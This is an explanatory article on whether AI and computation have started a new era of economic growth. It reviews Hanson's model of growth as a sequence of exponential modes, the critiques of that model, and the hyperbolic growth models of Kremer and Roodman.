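# Whether a New Era of Economic Growth, Driven by Computation, Has Begun

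## What a growth mode is and what it would mean for a new one to have begun

Economic historians often divide the human past into three eras: foraging, farming and industry. Economic output took thousands of years or more to double among foragers, centuries among farmers, and decades once industry had spread. Some economists and writers on technology expect computers to bring a fourth era, and a few think they already have.

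A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly steady rate, driven by the same main process. The proposed fourth mode is a computational era, in which the stock of computing and other machinery, instead of the number of human workers, limits what an economy can produce. The economist Jakub Growiec's "digital era" is a related, broader idea. Whether the computational era has begun depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "begun" means, so people who agree on the facts may still give opposite answers.

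### Growth rates and doubling times

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, after allowing for changes in prices. For one country the usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP); for the whole world it is gross world product. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. Since each year's growth builds on the last, a steady percentage rate makes output double at regular intervals. If output grows by g percent a year, the doubling time in years is

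ln 2 / ln(1 + g/100), or roughly 70/g when g is small.

An economy that grows 4.3 percent a year doubles in about 16 years. At 1 percent, doubling takes about 70 years, and at 0.1 percent it takes about 700. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At those rates, the world economy would double in about 20 and 23 years, respectively. Economists who write about much faster growth use the term "explosive growth" for rates of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. At 30 percent, output would double in under three years.

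### Foraging, farming and industry

For most of their existence humans lived by hunting and gathering. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted steady-growth eras to estimates of world output and found that output doubled about every 224,000 years in the foraging era. No actual band of foragers grew that slowly for long. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that foraging peoples in historical records typically grew by 1 to 3 percent a year, which would turn a hundred people into billions in under 2,000 years. Radiocarbon dates from prehistoric Australia and North America imply a rate nearer 0.04 percent. They explain the difference by arguing that populations boomed and crashed, and that archaeological dating is too coarse to show more than the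 average. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Finland show one such crash between 1645 and 1655, after years of rapid growth and amid complaints of hunger and scarce game. Even at 0.04 percent a year, a population doubles in under 2,000 years, far faster than Hanson's estimate. His figure averages over two million years and rests on only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. Long-run growth among foragers was therefore very slow, but its rate is not known to within a factor of ten.

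Farming began around 10,000 years ago. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* gives 0.1 percent a year as the typical population growth of the farming era, which implies a doubling time of about 700 years. Hanson's fit gives 909 years. Growth sped up well after farming began. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, the population of early farmers in the Fertile Crescent grew about as fast as that of hunter-gatherers in western North America for thousands of years. This is consistent with Hanson's estimate that farming became the larger part of world output only around 4900 BC. Growth was also uneven. *A model of long-term population growth* describes how population surged in many regions as they took up farming, then births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries.

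Through all of this, income per person stayed close to subsistence. Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798. When people produced more food, more of their children survived, and the larger population had to live off the same land, so output per person fell back. This fits Newberry's finding of two transitions in world population, at the coming of farming and of industry, but only one in income per person, around 1800. The flat income before 1800 is partly an assumption, since nobody recorded world income in antiquity. The economic historian Angus Maddison assumed near-subsistence incomes before 1500, and J. Bradford De Long inferred early incomes from population growth.

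The industrial era dates from the late eighteenth century. In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, Kuznets (1971) suggested dividing economic history into epochs, each with its own "epochal innovation," a breakthrough in knowledge that sustains growth for a long time across much of the world. He thought the modern epoch's breakthrough was the use of science as the basis of technology. He listed six marks of the epoch: fast growth of both population and output per head, fast-rising productivity, a rapid shift of work out of farming, equally rapid social change, the reach of rich countries across the globe, and the failure of three-quarters of humanity to come close to what the technology allowed. Families also had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output stopped leading to extra people. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), the researcher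 Tamay Besiroglu argues that this is why growth settled at a steady pace when it might have kept accelerating. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and has more recently taken 20 to 25 years to double.

The size of this last jump depends on the baseline. Compared with Hanson's average for the farming era, a doubling time of 20 years is a 45-fold speed-up. But by Hanson's own account, world output was already doubling in about a century by 1750, and compared with that the speed-up is fivefold. A forecast that the next transition will resemble the last one is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the baseline.

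### What output depends on

Economists usually describe production as a matter of two inputs: labour, meaning hours of human work, and capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the like. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, though many long series count workers because nobody recorded the hours. A standard formula is

Y = A × K^θ × L^(1−θ),

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and θ a fraction, commonly about one third. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity: the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Better methods and new ideas raise it, but so does any error in measuring the inputs.

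The formula lets economists split growth into sources. The growth rate of output per worker equals the growth rate of A plus θ times the growth rate of capital per worker. In the United States between 1947 and 2017, GDP per worker grew 1.8 percent a year and capital per worker 1.4 percent, according to *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019). If θ is one third, growth in capital per worker accounts for just under half a percentage point of the 1.8, and growth in total factor productivity accounts for the other 1.3.

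In a competitive economy, θ is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital; the labour share is the part that goes to workers. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the steadiness of these shares among several regularities of industrial economies. He also observed that output per worker and capital per worker rise at steady rates, while the return on capital and the ratio of capital to output show no trend. These regularities had long been textbook material by 2010, when Jones and Romer published *The New Kaldor Facts*.

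Kaldor's regularities hold only loosely. He wrote that productivity growth showed no recorded tendency to fall, but it fell within a decade or so. Herrendorf and colleagues find that American GDP per worker grew 2.7 percent a year in 1947–67 and 1.4 percent in 1967–87, and that the American labour share has declined since 1990. Still, they consider constant trends a reasonable first description of the post-war data. The growth rate can evidently halve within a single growth mode, so a rise from 1.4 percent back to 2.7 would not by itself mean that an economy had left the industrial mode.

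The regularities depend on how well capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. The same measure applies to pairs of goods. Inputs are good substitutes when the elasticity is above one, and the scarce input limits output when it is below one. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, weighted equally, and produces one unit of output. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional capital could raise it above two units. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is one and about thirtyfold if it is two.

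In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is now one or lower. Because machines can be accumulated but workers cannot, sustained growth has needed technology that raises each worker's productivity, by about 2 percent a year in developed countries. If capital became a good enough substitute for labour, accumulating machines could drive growth. In most of the models they review, growth then speeds up sharply and labour's share of income falls towards zero, which would end the steady growth and steady income shares that Kaldor described.

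### Four things that resemble a new growth mode

A business-cycle boom can raise growth for several years. When firms and governments spend more, idle workers and machines come back into use, and output rises faster than the economy's capacity to produce. The rise ends when the slack or the spending runs out. Investment in AI has worked this way so far. The IMF treats it as a boost to demand, and it remains to be seen whether it will become a boost to supply by raising productivity, according to Hou Xintong's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后歆桐, 2026). A data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it, even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

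An invention can also raise the level of output once without changing its later growth rate. If a technology makes an economy 20 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread, growth runs about 1.8 percentage points higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate, while output stays 20 percent above its former path. Data from those ten years would look like the start of a new era. The surges that followed the adoption of farming in particular regions were partly of this kind, because the same land could feed more people and growth slowed once the population reached the new limit.

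Poorer countries can grow very fast by adopting methods that richer ones have already worked out. Jones and Romer list as a basic fact of growth that rates vary more the further countries are from the technology frontier. The IMF projected 2026 growth of 7.0 percent for India and 2.3 percent for the United States, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If enough large countries catch up at once, the world growth rate rises even though the frontier moves no faster. In 1971, after two decades of unusually fast growth in many developed countries, Kuznets asked whether science had expanded what was possible, or whether countries were catching up with existing possibilities and recovering ground lost in depression and war. He left the question open. Herrendorf and colleagues, with half a century more data, set aside Japan and the large economies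 of continental Europe as cases of catch-up.

Another general-purpose technology within the industrial era would be the hardest of the four to tell apart from a new mode. Economists define a general-purpose technology as one that, like electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kuznets listed steam, electric power, the internal combustion engine and early electronic computation as successive inventions within one epoch. In his view, industrial growth consists of such technologies, each taking over as the gains from an older one run out. The American record is broadly consistent with this view. As computers spread through the economy between 1967 and 2007, GDP per worker grew by 1.4 and then 1.7 percent a year, more slowly than before most firms owned a computer. A computer that helps accountants do more work still leaves output limited by the number of accountants.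 A computational era would require machinery to replace human work so widely that output could keep growing without more or better workers.

### Three meanings of "has begun"

Someone who says a new growth mode has begun may mean any of three things. In the sector sense, a small part of the economy already grows at the new rate. In the source sense, the main source of growth has changed. In the aggregate sense, the whole economy's growth rate has risen and will stay higher.

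Hanson gives a possible example of a growth mode that had begun only in the sector sense. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750. World output then took about a century to double, and it didn't grow as fast as the number of journals until the twentieth century. Hanson suggests, though only as a weak suggestion, that science was the seed of industrial growth. If so, the industrial mode had begun in one part of the economy long before anyone could have detected it in total output. Such a delay is unsurprising, because a small sector adds little to total growth at first, even if it grows quickly. For example, a sector that makes up 1 percent of an economy and grows 40 percent a year, while everything else grows 3 percent, raises total growth only to 3.4 percent. If it keeps that pace, total growth reaches 4.7 percent after five years and 9.6 percent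 after ten.

Hanson notes that fast-growing processes almost always slow down as the size of the total economy comes to limit them. The sector sense is therefore the easiest to satisfy and the least informative, because many industries have grown at 40 percent for a while, and we can tell only in hindsight which of them, if any, was growing at "the new rate".

The source of growth could change without growth accelerating. Suppose machines do all the work, including making the machines. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek use, capital then grows each year by sA − d, where s is the fraction of output that people invest, A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year (a different A from total factor productivity), and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If s is 25 percent, d is 5 percent and A is 0.32, the economy grows 3 percent a year, about as fast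 as the world economy does now, even though human labour no longer matters to it. If A is 1.4 instead, it grows 30 percent a year. In the slow case, GDP figures might not reveal the change at all, but the labour share would.

Finally, growth could rise permanently while its source stays the same. In the models Besiroglu describes in the Hear This Idea interview, ideas come from people, and long-run growth roughly follows the growth of the population that produces them. If the number of human researchers began growing faster and kept doing so, growth would then rise everywhere, without an unusually fast sector or a new kind of input. A longer acceleration of the same sort may account for the industrial era. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether modern growth came from a fundamentally new mode or from a continuous acceleration that was already under way.

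The aggregate sense also takes the longest to establish, because it requires a lasting change in growth. Herrendorf and colleagues observe that permanent shifts from one steady growth rate to another are hard to detect and can usually be identified only long after they happen. A few years of fast growth would be equally consistent with a boom, a one-time rise in the level of output, or catch-up growth.

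## Long-run world output described as a sequence of exponential eras

A lasting rise in growth marks a new mode only if economies move from one steady growth rate to another. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put this idea into a formula by fitting a series of steady-growth eras to world output. He also used the formula to forecast when the next mode would arrive and how fast it would grow. The May 2000 version of his paper, which he revised several times, sets out the model with its tables.

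### The data and the formula

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to AD 2000. Most came from De Long, who inferred early incomes by assuming that population growth rises linearly with income per person when incomes are low. The two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, are Hanson's replacements for forty-year-old guesses from a single source. For all but the last few centuries, the series is therefore essentially a population series, and a model that fits it well mostly fits guesses about population.

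His first model adds together several quantities that each grow at a fixed rate. The slow ones make up nearly all of the total at first, and the fast ones overtake them later. With four terms, which double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, the average error was 1.8 percent by his measure, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. The 58-year term is awkward because it is the largest from 1730 to 1903 but corresponds to no recognised era. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot change slowly enough from farming to industry.

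His second model, which he preferred, drops that term and lets the pace of each transition vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

with a separate power a for each transition. When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, until at infinity total output equals whichever term is larger. As a falls towards zero, the transition stretches out without limit. The reason is that growth of the total is a weighted average of the growth of x and of y, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a). If a is small, y has to outgrow x enormously before its weight moves much.

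Three modes combined in this way have as many free parameters as the four-term sum and fit slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as a reference era before the first human era.

| Era | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Speed-up over previous era | Doublings of output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
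| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 | 144-fold | 9.2 by 2000 | 0.094 |

Hanson reads a power above one as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a power below one as a sign that the two helped each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farm technology. In the fitted formula, farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, which is less than three doublings at the farming rate. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, compared with 40 years in a plain sum.

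These powers describe the shape of a curve better than they describe an economic mechanism. In production theory, where the formula comes from, the power a is 1 minus the reciprocal of the elasticity of substitution and never exceeds one, so farming's 2.4 is outside the possible range. With a power of 0.094, total output at the midpoint of the transition is about 1,600 times either term, so the two terms cannot be sectors whose outputs add up to the total.

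### An industrial transition still under way

In the table, industry overtakes farming in 2020, more than two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began. This puzzled the programmer Hal Finney, who read a draft and asked whether farming still produced more than industry. Hanson replied in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), a mailing-list post, that growth midway through a transition is only half its final rate, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half-century was consistent with a final doubling time of 6.3 years. The May 2000 paper accepts the odd implication that much of the economy outside farming must still belong to the "old" mode.

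In Hanson's fit, output in the industry mode eventually doubles every 6.3 years, which means growth of 11.6 percent a year. His curve is still rising toward that rate. It implies that world growth should have been 5.7 percent in 2020 and should reach about 8 percent by 2100. World growth could therefore more than triple from its present rate and still be part of the transition to the industry mode. Only sustained growth above about 12 percent would be too fast for that mode to explain. An acceleration much faster than the curve's would also suggest a new mode, because the curve's growth rate now rises by just 0.3 of a percentage point per decade.

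So far the world has not followed the curve. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Hanson's curve implies a 2.7-fold increase over those 19 years, and steady growth at the fitted final rate would have produced an eightfold increase. The curve implies growth of just under 6 percent in each year from 2025 to 2027. The IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026 and its 3.4 percent forecast for 2027, reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), are little more than half that. The IMF's numbers already include a lift from AI investment, which was the main reason for the latest small upgrade, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

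Some of the gap comes from measurement. De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, quadruples the increase in output since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Spread evenly over the period, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding 0.7 points to the IMF's figures brings them to about 4 percent, which still leaves a large gap. De Long also published a series without the adjustment, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses that one.

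The trend in the growth rate is a bigger problem for the fit than its level. In a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson reports that the world economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961, but every 24 years since 1980. Those averages imply a doubling time of about 15 years between 1961 and 1980. Growth has therefore slowed over a period in which the curve shows it rising from 4 percent to nearly 6.

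Ege Erdil, a forecaster, suggests in *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022) that the fit puts the midpoint so late because industry spread gradually between countries. It took hold in Britain and the Netherlands, then in the rest of Europe, then in Japan and elsewhere, and a single curve for the whole world shows this staggered spread as one slow transition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion below the post that the spread of industry cannot explain the fitted speed, because even the early industrial economies were not growing at 12 percent a year. British output grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2 percent a year from then until the early 1900s.

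Christiano's point seems right, and it weakens the idea that the industrial mode is only half finished. If world growth jumped to 6 percent next year, it would be back on Hanson's curve, but this would be only weak evidence that the industrial mode was completing, because the data have been diverging from the curve for decades.

### When the next mode would come, and how fast

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows than the old one, and in how much the economy grows under the old mode before the new one replaces it.

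The transitions into hunting, farming and industry halved the doubling time 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 times, respectively. If the next transition halved the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years as many times, the new doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

The expected date of the next growth mode depends on how doublings are counted. One method measures how much larger each mode made world output than the earlier modes alone would have. By this measure, hunting produced 8.9 doublings, farming 7.6, and industry 9.2 by 2000. Industry passed farming's total in 1976 and hunting's in 1996, so the next mode is late. Hanson also counted only the doublings of each era's own term while it is the largest. By that method, industry's count starts in 2020 and, at 6.3 years per doubling, matches farming's in 2067 and hunting's in 2075.

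| Model | What is assumed to repeat | Candidate dates | Date using brain growth | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | Doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| Three modes with fitted powers | Doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Three modes with fitted powers | Doublings of the largest term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

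The precision of the one-to-two-week estimate, which Hanson called remarkable, depends on choosing the three-mode model. That model's total squared error is only 8.5 percent smaller than the plain sum's. The plain sum allows a doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years, because it splits the rise of industry into two smaller accelerations, of about 15-fold and about fourfold. An economy that doubles every four years grows 19 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

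The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced the first draft, Hanson expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. In the May 2000 paper, he gives a doubling time of weeks and finds the conclusion hard to escape. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he writes of "days, not years", but the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That version keeps the three modes and both ways of combining them. The parameters seem to have hardly changed, since a mailing-list summary from September 2001, *Re: technological accleration?*, gives 904 years for farming and the same figures as before for hunting and industry. Two weeks is also a matter of days, so the main change in December was that Hanson claimed less confidence.

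Hanson described how such a transition might unfold in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) circulated on another mailing list. Suppose world growth is 6 percent in 2039 and 2040, about where the curve puts it. A transition as gradual as the industrial one would then raise growth to 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. In the essay, Hanson places the transition after about seven more doublings of output in the industrial era, and allows seventy years for them. Seven doublings would take 140 to 170 years at the 20 to 24 years per doubling that he later reported.

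In 2008 Hanson restated the forecast for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He wrote that past transitions sped growth up between 60- and 250-fold, so an economy that doubles every 15 years would soon double every week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month.

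The slip matters because the two starting points belong to different accounts of the present. In 2004 Hanson wrote that the industrial transition was "not over yet". The 2008 article treats 15 years as the steady doubling time that industry was approaching, and gets its 60-fold figure by comparing this with the earlier doubling time of 900 years. It also reports that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, whereas the earlier curve rises from 3.7 to 5.2 percent over those years. If the 2008 account is correct, the industrial mode has no faster phase to come, and a lasting rise in world growth would need another explanation.

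### How much two or three transitions can support

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth in output, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the industrial midpoint around 2060. Its final doubling time was still almost the same as in the fit to the full data, 6.4 years against 6.3, and Hanson concluded that such fits estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

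That conclusion is generous to the model. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, so the agreement shows only that the estimate is stable when a century of data is added, not that it is correct. On the one forecast Hanson could check against events, his preferred model did worse than its rival.

Someone in the farming era who had Hanson's figures for brains, hunting and farming, and who expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting, would have forecast the next mode for about AD 3200, with a doubling time of four to six years. Output began to grow faster in the eighteenth century, some 1,400 years earlier, and its doubling time has not yet fallen below about 15 years. The error in timing is only about one and a half doublings, which would take 30 to 40 years at today's pace. The method does better here than one might expect, but this is a single trial.

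A commenter on Erdil's post objected that two transitions are too few to establish a curve. The transitions to farming and industry may have had little in common, and calling both "phase" changes suggests a shared law that nobody has demonstrated.

Erdil's own forecast is a good illustration of how little two observations can settle. He treats the number of doublings in an era as a random draw and takes 8.9 and 7.5 as the two completed cases, with at least 10 doublings so far for industry. He starts with almost no assumption about how long eras tend to last. If the draws follow an exponential distribution, in which an era is equally likely to end at each further doubling, the chance that industry ends within the next d doublings is

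1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + d))²,

where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts. That makes 29 percent for the next five doublings, or about a century at recent growth rates, with a median wait of 11 doublings. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer eras. The chance for the next five doublings then drops to 10 percent, and the median wait becomes about 175 doublings. He preferred the exponential version, since hundreds of doublings would probably run into physical limits. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from outside the data.

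A transition is never overdue in either version. The industrial era has lasted longer, counted in doublings, than the hunting and farming eras did, which is evidence that eras can outlast those two. On this reasoning, the fact that Hanson's dates of 1976 and 1996 have passed without a transition should lengthen the predicted wait for the next one.

The simplest version of the argument ignores dates and estimates the chance of another jump in growth from the fact that there have already been two. Ben Garfinkel, whose *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) mostly concerns hyperbolic growth, thinks the probability of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent. That probability is not a reason to expect the jump this century in particular.

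The two observations are also less certain than they appear in the table. Erdil notes that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 BC instead of 2 million BC. Its doubling time would then be about 22,000 years, and the speed-up from hunting to farming would shrink from 246-fold to about 25-fold. A 25-fold speed-up from industry's 6.3-year doubling time would give a doubling time of three months.

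Hanson enlarges the sample by looking further back. In the 2008 article he counts five eras, adding the growth of animal brains and the expansion of the universe, though he calls the early ones very speculative. These additions do not help much, because brain size is not output. He could equally have picked the mass of the largest animal, which doubled every 70 million years and would make the speed-up into hunting twice as large. It is easy to find a series of accelerations when one can choose a different quantity for each era.

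The three-mode model also has eight free parameters for 54 data points. Christiano argues that a formula this flexible would match almost any accelerating series, and he suspects that it would fit the output of a smoothly accelerating random process about as well. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman adds that Hanson never specified how the errors behave, which leaves no rigorous way to say that one model is better than another.

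Roodman also objects in his own paper that the formula requires every later mode to have existed already two million years ago, too small to notice. He is right. If the industrial term doubles every 6.3 years, then a thousand years before 2020 it was smaller by a factor of about 10^48 and amounted to far less than one person's work.

In the May 2000 paper, Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, so farming required enough hunters and industry required enough farmers. This explanation is much more believable than a literal reading of the formula, which Hanson did not intend, but it gives no date for the next mode because nobody knows the size at which that mode would become possible.

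### What Hanson came to think

Hanson had doubts from the start. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), written the same year as the first draft of the growth paper, he argued that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth soon, because an economy takes a long time to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. A separate extrapolation from savings rates gave a date of about 2150. When Finney circulated the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile the two arguments.

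The essay and the 2008 article suggest an answer. Most inventions improve a small part of the economy and barely change its growth rate. Human labour is different, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace nearly all workers would meet the demanding condition set in the 1998 paper. Hanson maintains this view in a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He argues that people can imagine millions of self-reinforcing processes, but perhaps five in all of history have started a faster mode, so being able to imagine one is no reason to expect it. He makes an exception for factory-made substitutes for workers because standard growth theory already allows for such an effect. As in the original forecast, more or less, the post predicts a transition in roughly the next century and an economy that doubles every month or faster within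 five years of its start. The forecast now rests as much on the argument about labour as on the pattern of past eras.

Hanson also looked for support in archaeology. *Testing My Growth Model*, another of his posts, says that if the model is right, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters in South Africa were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages. These finds suggest gradual change, but the fitted power of 2.4 makes the switch to farming sharp, with most of it falling between about 6100 and 3700 BC. A slow build-up over tens of thousands of years is hard to reconcile with that value, though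 it fits the looser idea of a sequence of modes.

Around 2023, Hanson began to write about a different ending for the industrial era. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, so it will nearly stop when falling birth rates shrink the population. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he estimates that population will peak in about thirty years, and that the world can expect roughly 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. At 24 years per doubling, that is between two and a half and four more doublings of output. He thought at the time that cheap human-level AI would be hard to build before then. If nobody builds it, he expects the industrial mode to give way to a long decline, perhaps lasting centuries, with no faster mode until birth rates recover.

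## Descriptions of history that have no separate eras

Hanson's models assume that output has grown at a few distinct rates, each steady for a long time. Other researchers describe the past without steady rates. In one description, growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years or more, because larger economies tend to grow faster. In another, productivity rises by about the same amount every year, so its percentage growth slowly declines. A single formula covers all of these possibilities:

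growth rate = s × y^B.

Here y is output, population or productivity, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of y. If B is zero, y grows at a steady percentage rate, as it does within one of Hanson's eras. If B is above zero, the percentage rate rises as y grows. If B is −1, y rises by the same amount, s, every year.

### More people, more ideas

The case for one long acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Malthus's view that technology limits how many people the land can feed. A larger population has more ideas, which improve technology and so feed a still larger population. If each person is equally likely to think of something useful, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its level, so B equals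 1. Kremer reported that estimates of world population fit this prediction. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change. That comparison requires only a rough ranking of populations, but few such societies existed.

Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, and De Long (1998) reproduce Kremer's population figures, which imply these growth rates:

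| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 5 | 0.05 |
| 3000–1000 BC | 14 | 0.06 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.51 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 | 0.73 |

The growth rate rises enormously over the whole table, but not in proportion to population. The population was twelve times as large in AD 1 as in 3000 BC, so a proportional growth rate would have risen from 0.06 to nearly 0.8 percent a year. Instead it fell to 0.04 percent. Most of the acceleration came before 1000 BC or after AD 1500, with no upward trend in between.

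The relationship broke down again in the twentieth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the formula to gross world product. Output measures an economy's capacity to innovate better than population does, and output growth has slowed less than population growth. He estimated from data for 10,000 BC to 2019 that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, whereas it would double the rate if B were 1.

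Any B above zero leads to infinite output at a finite date. Suppose the next doubling of output takes 20 years. If B is 1, the doubling after that takes 10 years, the one after that 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. If B is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, and they all fit into 63 years. If B is 0.1, they fit into about 300 years. In general, the time until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate.

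Roodman derives this behaviour from standard growth theory. In the textbook model, growth settles at a steady rate because economists assume that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output cannot affect. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives an example without that assumption. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to four. In the next generation the economy can add four units of each input instead of one, which triples each input from two to six and multiplies output by nine, to 36. The acceleration can continue even if each new idea costs more than the last, provided that the capacity to pay for ideas rises fast enough.

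History is not this smooth, so Roodman added a random shock at every instant, much as financial economists do when they model share prices. He also let the economy lose some of its productive capacity each year. A lucky shock has lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster. In one of his 20 simulated histories from 10,000 BC, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000. He chose a formula for the size of the shocks that keeps the mathematics solvable, and concedes that it may misstate how much of history was due to chance.

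Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, but Roodman had fitted the model to those same observations, which makes the close match less impressive. In a harder test, he predicted each observation after fitting the model only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, its errors would show no such pattern. It predicts neither the speed of the industrial take-off nor the steadiness of recent growth, which are the main reasons for believing in separate eras.

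### The year 2047

Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman's paper appeared in a public archive in May 2026, but its text and estimates, including the 2047 date, are from June 2020.

Roodman's median date for the explosion changes only modestly when he uses different data. Including the million years before 10,000 BC gives 2041, or 2060 if he also uses annual figures after 1950. The date changes more as recent years are added. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of history delayed the projected explosion by 16 years, to 2047. With De Long's output series, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022.

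Slow growth in recent decades explains the delay. If B is 0.55 and the shocks are ignored, output would have had to be growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 28 years. Growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. If growth starts at 3 percent, the same formula reaches infinity in about 60 years. The model fits the level of output over twelve thousand years well, but it fits the present growth rate poorly, and a forecast for this century depends most on that rate.

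Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working somewhere, as physical theories do outside the conditions they describe. Inventions take time to spread, people change how much they invest, and the energy reaching the Earth is limited. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse.

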